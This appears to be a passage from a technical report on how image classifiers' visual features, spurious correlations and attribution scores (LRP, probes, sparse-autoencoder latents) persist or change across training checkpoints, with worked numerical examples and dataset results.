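# How visual features and their attributions persist or change when an image classifier is trained further

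## What it means for a feature and its attribution to persist

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and scores each class on a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled photographs, adjusting its weights step by step to reduce its errors. They usually keep training it after the first usable version, sometimes with newer photographs or added classes. At intervals they save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Any explanation of how the classifier works describes one particular checkpoint.

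Suppose a classifier sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds in its training set have water behind them, so the bird's shape and the water both help predict the label, and the trained network uses both. An analyst makes heatmaps in which the bird's bill and the water light up. The developers then train the network further, and in the new heatmaps the bill is brighter and the water dimmer. The network may have stopped using the water, or it may no longer be able to detect water at all. It may also be that nothing important changed in the network and the heatmaps changed for some technical reason.

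### Features, concepts and attributions

A feature is a visual pattern that some part of the network responds to. The part may be a single unit, a direction in the space of activations (the numbers a layer computes for an image), or a latent of a sparse autoencoder, which is an auxiliary network that splits activations into many rarely active components. A concept is a feature that people can name, such as "beak" or "water background". An attribution is a score for how much a pixel, feature or concept contributed to a prediction, and a heatmap displays these scores over the image. The score is called relevance when it is computed by a propagation method such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the layers.

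A core feature, such as the bird's bill or webbed feet, belongs to the object. A spurious feature, such as the lake, correlates with the label in the training data but does not belong to the object. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists others from earlier work: flowers appear in most photographs labelled "butterfly", and networks used hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays to recognise pneumonia.

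Some authors define "feature" or "spurious" partly by what the model uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, require that a feature be causally relevant to the model's behaviour. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) counts a correlation as spurious only if the model relies on it. Such definitions are awkward for following a model through training, because a network can keep detecting water after it stops using it, and we need a way to describe that. In this report, "spurious" describes the relation between a feature and the data, whether or not the model uses the feature.

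### Ways of training a model further

Continued training means any weight updates that start from an existing checkpoint. The simplest kind is more epochs (full passes through the data) on the same photographs. Every weight can change, but the data contain no new evidence that water is an unreliable cue for waterbirds. Fine-tuning continues on a new dataset or task, where water may appear with waterbirds more or less often. Developers can also add classes, such as penguins, which enlarges the output layer and makes old and new classes share the same features. Or they can freeze everything below the output and refit only the last layer, which turns features into class scores. This keeps the features fixed and can change only how much each one counts in the decision.

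Retraining from scratch starts from new random weights. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that neurons may have entirely different roles in two separately trained instances of the same model, so a unit that detected water in the old network has no natural successor in the new one. Continued training starts from the existing weights, so each unit does have a predecessor. Even so, Barez and colleagues warn that a feature found at one checkpoint cannot be assumed to have a counterpart at the next, because the network may have reorganised its activations in between.

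The difference matters for testing explanations. One family of tests alters the training images according to an attribution method's scores, trains a model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) replaces the full retraining here with fine-tuning the explained model, and then with fine-tuning only its classification head. The head-only version ran 100 times faster with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs. It also stays closer to the explained model.

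### Encoded, relied on, attributed

There are now three separate questions about the water. Does the network still encode it, meaning someone could recover it from the internal activations? Does the prediction rely on it, so that changing the water changes the prediction? And what does the attribution method show?

A classifier with two features is enough to pull the answers apart. Let the layers below the output boil each photograph down to a shape value *s*, which is +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, and a background value *b*, which is +1 for water and −1 for land. The output layer computes

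z = w_s · s + w_b · b

and the classifier answers "waterbird" when z is above zero. At the first checkpoint w_s = 1 and w_b = 2. Further training leaves *s*, *b* and w_s as they were and lowers w_b to 0.5.

The network encodes the background exactly as well as before, since each photograph's *b* is unchanged, but it relies on the background less. If land replaces water behind a waterbird, the score at the first checkpoint drops from 3 to −1, which flips the answer. After the update, the score drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the answer stays the same. A common attribution for a linear model multiplies each feature by its weight. For a waterbird on water, this gives the background 2 at first and 0.5 later, which correctly reflects the reduced reliance. The network still has its water detector despite the lower attribution, and a later update could raise the weight again without the network having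 to learn anything about water.

Rescaling can also mislead. If the analyst makes the attributions sum to 100%, the share attributed to the bird's shape rises from a third to two thirds, although neither the shape feature nor its weight changed.

How much a model still relies on a feature depends on how reliance is measured. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, remove a cue and measure the drop in the predicted class's score, noting that the predicted label need not change. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, correlate the model's predicted labels with a feature on data where core and spurious features are independent. In the example, the drop in score shrinks from 4 to 1, so some reliance remains by the first measure, but the correlation with the background goes from 1 to 0, so none remains by the second. Both results are correct, so anyone who claims that a model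 "no longer relies on" a feature should say which measure they used.

### When only the attribution moves

If we change only the coding of the background in the first checkpoint, so that water is 2 and land is 0, a constant of −2 in the output layer makes up for the shift. Every photograph gets the same score as before, and replacing water with land still lowers the score by 4. But feature times weight now attributes 4 to the water instead of 2.

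| | First checkpoint | After further training | First checkpoint, recoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on background | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Background recoverable from activations | yes | yes | yes |
| Drop in score when land replaces water | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Attribution to the water behind a waterbird | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built this case with real networks. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for values from −1 to 0 by changing the first layer's bias to cancel the shift. Both had 98.3% accuracy and gave identical outputs for corresponding images. Heatmaps of the plain gradient (how much the score changes with each pixel) were also identical, but those of gradient times input differed. Integrated gradients, which scores an image against a reference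 image, gave the same heatmaps for both networks with a black reference but different ones with an all-zero reference. Ordinary training would not produce this exact shift, but a change in how a team preprocesses its images could.

An attribution can also change while the input and the predicted probabilities stay the same. A classifier turns its class scores, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding any function g(x) to all the logits therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged but shifts the gradient of every logit by the gradient of g. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this fact to alter a heatmap meant to locate a soccer ball, made with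 the popular method Grad-CAM, while the heatmap computed from the probabilities stays the same. These constructed examples prove that an attribution can change on its own, but not how often it does. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does nothing directly to keep g from changing between checkpoints.

The ambiguity also affects tests of reliance. Wang and Lu measure the drop in a single logit, which changes with g. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that pixel-deletion tests use the change in probabilities or accuracy, and that seems safer for comparing checkpoints.

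Steady attributions can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, and such a method would produce much the same heatmap however training changed the model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score that is close to 1 when attributions hardly change between successive checkpoints. That stability is desirable for the recoded network, but in the first example, an attribution method that scored 1 would have missed a real fall in reliance.

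### Testing what a network encodes

Researchers can't read *s* and *b* directly from a real network, so they fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the frozen activations *h* of one layer and predicts a property from them, usually as softmax(W*h* + *c*), with only W and *c* learned. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because probes measure the model without influencing it. To find out whether the bird classifier encodes the background, researchers train a probe to tell water from land and test it on photographs left out of the probe's training.

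High probe accuracy still needs to be compared with a baseline. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained digit classifier, its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so decodable information need not be something the network learned. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control in which researchers train the probe on random labels and subtract the accuracy it reaches, which reflects memorisation. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that accurate probes for a concept also often rely heavily on features that merely accompany it. If 95% of birds stand in front of the matching background, a "water" probe could score 95% by detecting the type of bird. Researchers can prevent this by fitting and testing the probe on photographs in which bird types and backgrounds are balanced.

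Even a sound probe doesn't establish whether a model relies on the feature it decodes, which Belinkov treats as a main limitation of probing. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that decodability and reliance can differ in both directions. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, to count black shapes on a grid. They then copied a patch's activations from one image into the model's run on another to test whether the predicted count changed to match. In the middle layers it did, although probes on those patches recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying the patches had no effect. The study used artificial images and a single checkpoint, but one clear case is enough to show that reliance can't be inferred from a probe alone.

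### Worst-group accuracy and the two standard datasets

Accuracy by group is a behavioural sign of reliance that is easier to measure. Researchers split the test images by class and spurious attribute, for instance into waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land, and report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups. When 95% of the birds appear on matching backgrounds, the two-feature classifier has 95% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy at its first checkpoint, because it misclassifies every bird on the wrong background. After the update, both are 100%.

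*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. The smallest group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

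Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training, which minimises the average loss with no correction for spurious features, reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. Average accuracy can also change little during training while worst-group accuracy changes a lot. On Waterbirds, the average was already 93.8% after one epoch, when worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, and worst-group accuracy was 60.0% after 300 epochs. However, worst-group accuracy is an indirect sign of reliance on spurious features. The fully trained network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so some of its errors on new exceptions may come from having memorised so few.

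Kirichenko and colleagues used Waterbirds to separate what a network encodes from what it relies on. A network trained on nearly the same data had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images (Sagawa's figure was 60.0%, which shows how much it varies with the training set-up). On the same birds against plain grey, it reached 93.7%. When every bird in the training set appeared against its usual background, the figures were 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on grey. The networks could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds were overriding that ability. Some of it may have come from ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs on which the networks' starting weights were trained, but Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without this pretraining.

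### Who needs the answer

An old explanation, such as a list of labelled units or a saved probe, is tied to particular activations. Whether it can be reused depends first on whether, for example, the unit labelled "water" still responds to water. Unchanged accuracy does not show that it does, because Barez and colleagues report from work on language models that the components that carry out a computation can change while the computation persists.

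Someone who deploys an updated model cares mostly about which features it relies on. The new version may rely on backgrounds more than the old one did, even at the same average accuracy, and the existing safety tests were run on the old version. *Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes an update audit, which checks how reliance on each input feature changed when model B replaced model A, and whether that fits the change in the outputs. It tries this on classical methods such as logistic regression and random forests, with three small datasets. The input features there are table columns that stay the same after the update. A deep image classifier learns its features during training, so the auditor has to find them again in the new checkpoint before comparing reliance on them.

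## Labelling features and matching them between checkpoints

To audit the bird classifier after an update, an analyst lists the old checkpoint's features, decides which belong to the bird and which to the scenery, and then looks for each one in the new checkpoint. Mistakes in labelling or matching carry over into the later analysis. If the analyst pairs the old water feature with a new feature for webbed feet, a difference in their relevance will look like a change in the model even though it comes from the wrong match.

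### Labels from human judges

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, paid people to label features as core or spurious for part of ImageNet. The features are the 2,048 units in the layer just before the class scores of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They chose a version trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because earlier work had found that units in such "robust" networks often respond to patterns that people recognise.

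Nobody can inspect 2,048 units for every class, so Singla and Feizi ranked the units by importance:

importance of unit j for class i = (mean activation of j on images predicted as i) × (weight from j to the score of i)

This is the feature-times-weight attribution of the two-feature bird classifier, averaged over images. They kept the top five units per class.

Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged each unit. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of where in each image it was active, and copies of the images that an optimiser had altered to activate the unit more. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers too much. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires. The workers also saw a description and a few examples of the class, and decided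 whether the unit responded to part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious.

The study covered 232 classes and five features for each, or 1,160 class-feature pairs. The workers judged 160 of these pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

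Five images are too few for testing a model, so Singla and Feizi took the 65 images in each class that most activated a feature and used their heatmaps as masks for that feature, which gave 52,521 images in total. To check the masks, they asked workers to compare the heatmaps for the five images with the strongest activation and the five with the weakest among the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers thought the heatmaps showed the same pattern. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes, with 4,370 core and 630 spurious class-feature pairs and at least one spurious feature in 357 classes. It used a harder check, with 260 images per pair, which succeeded for 96% of the core pairs but only 87% of the spurious ones. The masks for spurious features, which matter most for finding shortcuts,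 are therefore less reliable.

Each label applies to a pair of a class and a feature, because the same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. Singla and colleagues found a unit, probably a mountain detector, that was spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". If developers added the class "lake" to the bird classifier, its water feature would be core for the new class and still spurious for waterbirds. An analyst therefore has to add labels whenever developers add a class, even if the features don't change.

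These labels describe units in one robust network, which is usually not the network under audit. Unit 15 of the robust network has no connection with unit 15 of the bird classifier. The masks, however, can be used to test any network. The analyst adds noise to the masked region and measures the loss of accuracy. Singla and Feizi did this to a standard ResNet-50 that recognised 95.4% of "drake" images. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions such as the bird's head reduced it by at most 4.6. A team could repeat this test on every checkpoint without matching any units, but the test would show only which regions the network relies on, not what it encodes.

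Singla and Feizi expect the method to miss cues that no heatmap can locate, such as gender in CelebA. They also found more spurious features at the fourth and fifth ranks than at higher ranks, which suggests that a longer list per class would reveal more of them.

### Labels from the model's weights

The method in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* finds spurious features in vision transformers without human labels. It relies on a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates part of the transformer's computation using features that are rarely active. Each feature reads a certain pattern of activations at its own layer and writes to later layers. The connection from feature s to a later feature t has the weight

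w(s→t) = (sum of what s writes to the layers between s and t) · (pattern that t reads)

where the dot is an inner product. The features and their connections form a graph called a concept circuit.

For a given class, the method first picks the late feature with the most influence on the class score. It then sorts earlier features by the weight of their connection to that late feature and by how often they are active in the same images as it. A feature with a high weight and high co-activation counts as causal. One with a low weight and high co-activation counts as common but unimportant, such as a pattern shared by many classes. A feature with a high weight and low co-activation counts as spurious, on the reasoning that the model depends on something that seldom accompanies the object. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, the method identified graffiti as spurious for "freight car" and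 bird feeders as spurious for "hummingbird", both of which earlier research had reported.

There is decent evidence that the circuits contain features that are important for the models' accuracy. In a test over 50 random classes, replacing the ten highest-weighted features with their average activations lowered accuracy from 60% to 22% for CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions) and from 70% to 44% for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, but only from 76% to 62% for DINO, which learned from images without labels. Replacing random features instead left accuracy at 66% for CLIP and the ImageNet transformer, and 73% for DINO.

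That experiment doesn't test whether the rule separates core from spurious features, though, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does. First, water accompanies almost every waterbird in Waterbirds, so on those images the rule would probably label it causal. The method counts co-activation on images from three datasets to avoid the bias of any single one, but this helps only if the backgrounds vary between them. Second, interference can produce large raw weights between features that rarely occur together and have little to do with each other, which is why the circuits use weights multiplied by the frequency of co-activation. A large raw weight with little co-activation could therefore indicate a shortcut or just interference. An analyst can use the rule to list candidates, but people still need to inspect them.

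### Keeping the unit and checking its name

After labelling the features, the analyst needs to find them in the next checkpoint. The easiest way is to assume that each feature stays in the same unit and check whether that unit still responds to the same thing. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes Network Dissection, a method that automates this check. It uses images in which people have marked 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts, objects and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel.

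For each unit k, the method sets a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations. Let M be the region of an image where the unit exceeds its threshold, and L the region marked with concept c. The score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

summed over images, i.e. the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04. This is a low bar, and the names are rough. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters accepted the automatic names in 71% of their votes and names written by people in 91%.

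Zhou and colleagues used the method to see how units change during fine-tuning. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and fine-tuned it on Places, which shows scenes. In the last convolutional layer, conv5, 139 of 256 units (54.4%) kept their concept. When they fine-tuned from Places to ImageNet instead, 135 (52.7%) did.

Nearly half of the units (117) changed label in the first experiment, but most switched to something that looks similar. Zhou and colleagues found that the old and new concepts were similar in shape for 47 units, texture for 31, colour for 18 and type of object for 13. Only 8 had no clear similarity. Unit 15 began as a detector of white dogs and ended as a detector of waterfalls, after being labelled "white" and "crystalline" in between. Perhaps it responded to something like white streaks all along, and the best available label changed because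 the images changed. Each unit gets only its top-scoring label, so a small shift between two close scores is enough to change it.

The 54.4% figure has other weaknesses as a measure of persistence. The 139 and 117 units add up to the whole layer, so the count seems to include units whose best name fitted badly from the start. The experiment also had no control run that continued training on the original dataset, although Zhou and colleagues had seen units change concept in ordinary training. For example, two units of a scene classifier detected roads before detecting cars and airplanes.

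Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, found a similar survival rate under different conditions. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights of a ResNet-50, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. After they had removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally labelled units still had a label. About 70% of those had the same label as before, so roughly 56% of the labelled units kept their original label. That is high for a network that had to relearn almost everything, and it suggests that part of what a unit will detect is settled very early in training.

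Matching by unit fails when a feature moves to other units. Zhou and colleagues produced an extreme case by applying a random rotation to the 256 activations of conv5, which made every unit a mixture of the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can still give the same outputs, and a linear probe would find the same information. Yet the number of different concepts that single units detected fell by 80%. Training won't normally scramble a layer so thoroughly, but Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, makes it easier for features to rotate away from the units.

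### Sparse autoencoders, reused or trained anew

A sparse autoencoder looks for features in directions of activation space, so it doesn't need them to line up with units. Given the activations x of one layer for one image, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of z are the latents, and there are usually several times as many of them as there are entries of x. The reconstruction of x is x̂. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while allowing only a few latents to be active at once. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction. A latent's activation profile is its values over a fixed set of images. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained such an autoencoder on CLIP and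 extracted shapes, colours and kinds of object, along with the image patches in which they appear.

An analyst who has an autoencoder for the old checkpoint can apply it to the new one or train another. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, define a score for each option. Let A be the layer and checkpoint where latent k was found, and B the layer and checkpoint to search. Reusing the autoencoder gives

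s_reuse(k) = ρ(profile of k at A, profile of k when the old autoencoder reads B)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the images and so ignores a uniform rescaling of activations. A high score is good evidence that the feature is still encoded and that the old autoencoder can still read it. A low score is ambiguous. The feature may be gone, or it may have moved to a direction that the old autoencoder reads wrongly.

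Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, found that an autoencoder went stale in this way. They trained language models for five rounds on the models' own generated text, and trained matched models on real text. The original autoencoder reconstructed activations progressively worse in the models trained on generated text than in those trained on real text, although in the larger model the difference depended strongly on the layer. Fine-tuning the autoencoder after each round largely closed the gap.

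This looks like an attractive compromise, because each latent of the fine-tuned autoencoder has a predecessor in the old one. But good reconstruction does not guarantee that the latent kept its meaning. Gupte and colleagues explain why with a simplified linear autoencoder that reconstructs x as W Wᵀx. Replace W by WQ, where Q is a rotation. Then

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = W Q Qᵀ Wᵀ = W Wᵀ

and the reconstruction is exactly the same, while the latents change from z to Qᵀz. If Q turns a "water" and a "bill" latent by 45 degrees, one of the new latents responds to water and bill together and the other to the difference between them. A probe on all latents can still recover water perfectly, but no single latent stands for it any more. In the smaller of the two language models, probes that used only a few latents indeed remained worse after the fine-tuning, even though probes on all of them recovered. The larger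 model gave mixed results. Sparsity makes arbitrary rotations less likely in a real autoencoder, so the argument establishes a possibility that the analyst has to check.

With a new autoencoder for the new checkpoint, no latent has a predecessor, and the analyst looks for the best partner:

s_new(k) = the highest ρ(profile of k at A, profile of j at B) over all latents j

This score can follow a feature to a new direction if both autoencoders found it. One of them may have missed it, since *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learn partly different features. The best match among several hundred candidates will also sometimes have a positive correlation by chance. Järve and colleagues use the larger of s_reuse and s_new, which makes them less likely to declare a feature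 lost when one method merely failed to find it, but more likely to count a lost feature as surviving.

### A matching example

The following activations are invented for illustration. Three latents from an old checkpoint respond to water, reflections on still water and a duck's bill, respectively. A new autoencoder at the next checkpoint has three unlabelled latents.

| Photograph | Old: water | Old: reflections | Old: bill | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 |
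|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a still lake | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Sparrow by a still lake | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Duck on a rough sea | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Duck on grass | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sparrow in a tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Robin in a tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlations between the profiles are:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 |
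|---|---|---|---|
| Old: water | 0.97 | 0.14 | −0.71 |
| Old: reflections | 0.86 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Old: bill | 0.24 | 0.96 | −0.71 |

If each old latent is matched to the new latent it correlates with most, water and reflections both match New 1 and the bill matches New 2, so all three appear to survive. Alternatively, each new latent can be limited to one partner, and the Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the pairing with the highest total correlation. Here it pairs water with New 1, the bill with New 2 and reflections with New 3, for a total of 1.43. The last pair makes no sense, so a minimum correlation is needed to reject it. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, use this procedure for checkpoints of language models, with a minimum of 0.5. They label matched features "stable", unmatched old features "died" and unmatched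 new features "born". By their rule, reflections died and New 3, apparently a detector of trees, was born.

Neither result is quite right. New 1 responds more strongly to the two still lakes than to the rough sea, so some information about reflections remains, but no latent is devoted to them. The old features merged, which an analyst who sees only "survived" or "died" would miss. Such cases may be rare. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the two procedures on pairs of autoencoders and found almost identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. Continued training could make merging and splitting more common than in that comparison, and running both procedures and inspecting the features on which they disagree takes little effort.

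The choice of photographs can affect the matching more than the choice of algorithm. Suppose the analyst has no photographs of sparrows by lakes or ducks on grass, which removes the second and fourth rows of the table. The old water and bill latents now have identical profiles (3, 3, 0, 0), so no algorithm that uses profiles can tell which of them New 1 continues. The water latent even correlates slightly better with New 2, the bill detector (1.00), than with New 1 (0.96). Spurious features usually occur together with the object in this way, so the analyst should match on images in which objects and backgrounds vary independently, as when training a probe.

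Comparing the directions of the latents avoids this confusion, since water and bill can have the same profile but different directions. However, latents with similar directions can still affect the network's output differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired latents by direction between separately trained autoencoders for the same vision network, then removed each latent's contribution and, separately, its partner's, and compared the effects on the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first latent's effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and autoencoder size. In the layer with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though both their reading and their writing directions were similar.

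The reason is that two latents can write in the same direction while being active on different parts of the image. Li measures how much the contributions of two latents differ at their own layer by

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the angle between their directions, ρ here is the cosine similarity of their activations, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is close to zero only if all three are close to one. With equal strengths and c = ρ = 0.95, it is about 0.20. At 0.9 each it is already 0.38, above the limit of 0.25 that Li uses. This quick check predicted whether a pair would pass the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. An analyst could use it to screen matches between nearby checkpoints too, with the caveat that Li compared autoencoders of one unchanging network, and that a direction can itself turn during training. ConceptEvo,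 a method for following units through training, deals with that by placing the units of all checkpoints in one shared space.

### Following features through 300 epochs

Järve and colleagues applied their combined score to a complete training run of ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers. They trained it on ImageNet for 300 epochs, reaching 72.55% accuracy. For each layer of each checkpoint they studied, they trained an autoencoder with 960 latents on the class token, a vector of 192 numbers in which the transformer collects information about the whole image. They trained the autoencoders on 100,000 images and computed the activation profiles from 50,000 others. They then computed the similarity of a latent at one layer and epoch to every other layer and epoch, to map where and when the feature can be found. They repeated the study with a version of ImageNet that has only ten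 broad classes.

A feature counts as present wherever its similarity exceeds half of the highest value it reaches outside its starting point. This threshold adapts to each feature, but it can be lenient. If that highest value is only 0.3, any similarity above 0.15 counts. A feature counts as moved if its average layer shifts by more than one layer between the beginning and the end of its active period, unless it is spread over many layers.

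A feature "moves" here if it becomes easiest to detect in a different layer. Each transformer layer adds to the output of the one before it, so a feature that has become detectable in layer 4 may well still be present in layer 7. Features moved mostly toward earlier layers, and mostly in the first part of training. Where the movement was strongest, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. Movement toward deeper layers was rare, peaking at 4% of features. The deep layers settled earlier and more completely than the early layers.

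Some features found in early layers at early epochs remained detectable for much of the training, though they moved between layers. Those found in middle and deep layers early in training tended to disappear soon. For features found late in training, the average lifetime was fairly steady. An analyst should therefore search neighbouring layers too, because a feature missing from its original layer may only have moved.

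Features also became more specialised. Järve and colleagues call a latent class-specific if its normalised activation for one class is more than twice that for any other. Class-specific latents made up 70 of the 825 found at epoch 1 (8%), 259 of 959 at epoch 100 (27%), 401 of 1,308 at epoch 200 (31%) and 461 of 1,406 at epoch 300 (33%), so most of the rise came in the first hundred epochs. The type of a feature had no noticeable connection with whether it moved. A class-specific latent is not necessarily a core feature, since one that is active only for hummingbirds may detect the bird or the feeder. The study did not label features by whether they were core.

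The number of class-specific features also depends on the autoencoder used to find them. As Järve and colleagues point out, an autoencoder with 960 latents cannot have a separate latent for each of 1,000 classes. Latents in deep layers were more selective for particular classes with the ten broad classes than with the full ImageNet. An analyst who changes the autoencoder's size between two checkpoints could easily mistake the resulting difference for a change in the network.

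This study follows visual features through training in more detail than the others, but it covers one small architecture and one supervised training recipe. Järve and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, for either the network or the autoencoders, and they stopped training the autoencoders after 150 epochs for lack of computing power. They also did not test whether the late stability survives fine-tuning. Their recipe gradually lowered the learning rate, which scales the weight updates, and features would be expected to settle as the updates shrink, even without another cause. Fine-tuning usually raises the learning rate again and changes the data, so features that were stable at epoch 300 could start to move again.

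## Measuring how a feature's relevance changes during training

If an analyst can match a feature between two checkpoints, both networks encode it, but they may not use it equally. To find out, the analyst has to score the feature's relevance at each checkpoint on the same photographs, because measuring its activation is not enough. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the images that activate a feature most are not always the ones in which it matters most to the prediction, since its relevance also depends on what later layers do with it.

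### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the logit of one class and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's portion among that unit's own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method. In their basic rule, unit k passes to its input i the amount

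R(i←k) = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

where R_k is the relevance of k, a_i is the activation of i, and w_ik is the weight from i to k. The sum runs over all inputs h of k, so the fraction is the part of k's total input that came from i. The relevance of i is then the sum of the amounts it receives from all the units above it.

For each k the fractions add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer:

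logit = Σ relevance in the last hidden layer = … = Σ relevance of the pixels

This is the conservation property, and in practice it holds only approximately. The rule breaks down when the denominator is close to zero, so a small constant is usually added to it, and this constant absorbs some relevance. Bias terms can absorb some too.

Conservation also doesn't determine the individual scores. Suppose two inputs contribute +3 and −1 to a logit of 2. The rule above gives them relevances of 3 and −1. Bach and colleagues also discuss a rule that divides the logit in proportion to the absolute contributions, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. These also add up to 2, but the input that counted against the class now seems to support it. An analyst therefore needs to use the same rule at every checkpoint, preferably one that preserves signs.

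The sign of a feature's relevance matters especially for spurious features. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a classifier to recognise smiles in CelebA portraits to which they had added a watermark, usually a bolder one for smiling faces. In one portrait of an unsmiling person, the mouth had positive relevance for "not smiling", while the bold watermark had negative relevance and may have caused the classifier to answer wrongly.

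### Restricting the flow to one feature

A pixel heatmap adds up the contributions of all features, so it is hard to see which ones the network used. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, the ordinary LRP heatmap for a photograph of a northern flicker (a woodpecker) highlighted the bird's head, especially a black eye and a red stripe. But heatmaps for other birds almost always highlighted the head or upper body too. Two checkpoints could have nearly the same heatmap even if one used the colour of the stripe and the other its shape.

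Their method, concept relevance propagation, separates these contributions. It works on the channels of a convolutional layer, where the units in each channel detect the same pattern at different positions. The analyst runs LRP down to the chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel except the one of interest to zero, and continues down to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows where in the image that channel detected its pattern. By conservation, the heatmap's sum is the channel's contribution to the logit, and a sum over part of the image gives the contribution from that part. For the flicker, the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of its plumage, which isn't on the head.

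The method treats each channel as one concept, which is often only roughly true. To score sparse-autoencoder latents, an analyst can write the layer's activations as the sum of the latents' contributions and a reconstruction error, then divide the relevance among these terms by the same rule. Some of the relevance goes to the error, and that amount can also change between checkpoints.

### A small network at two checkpoints

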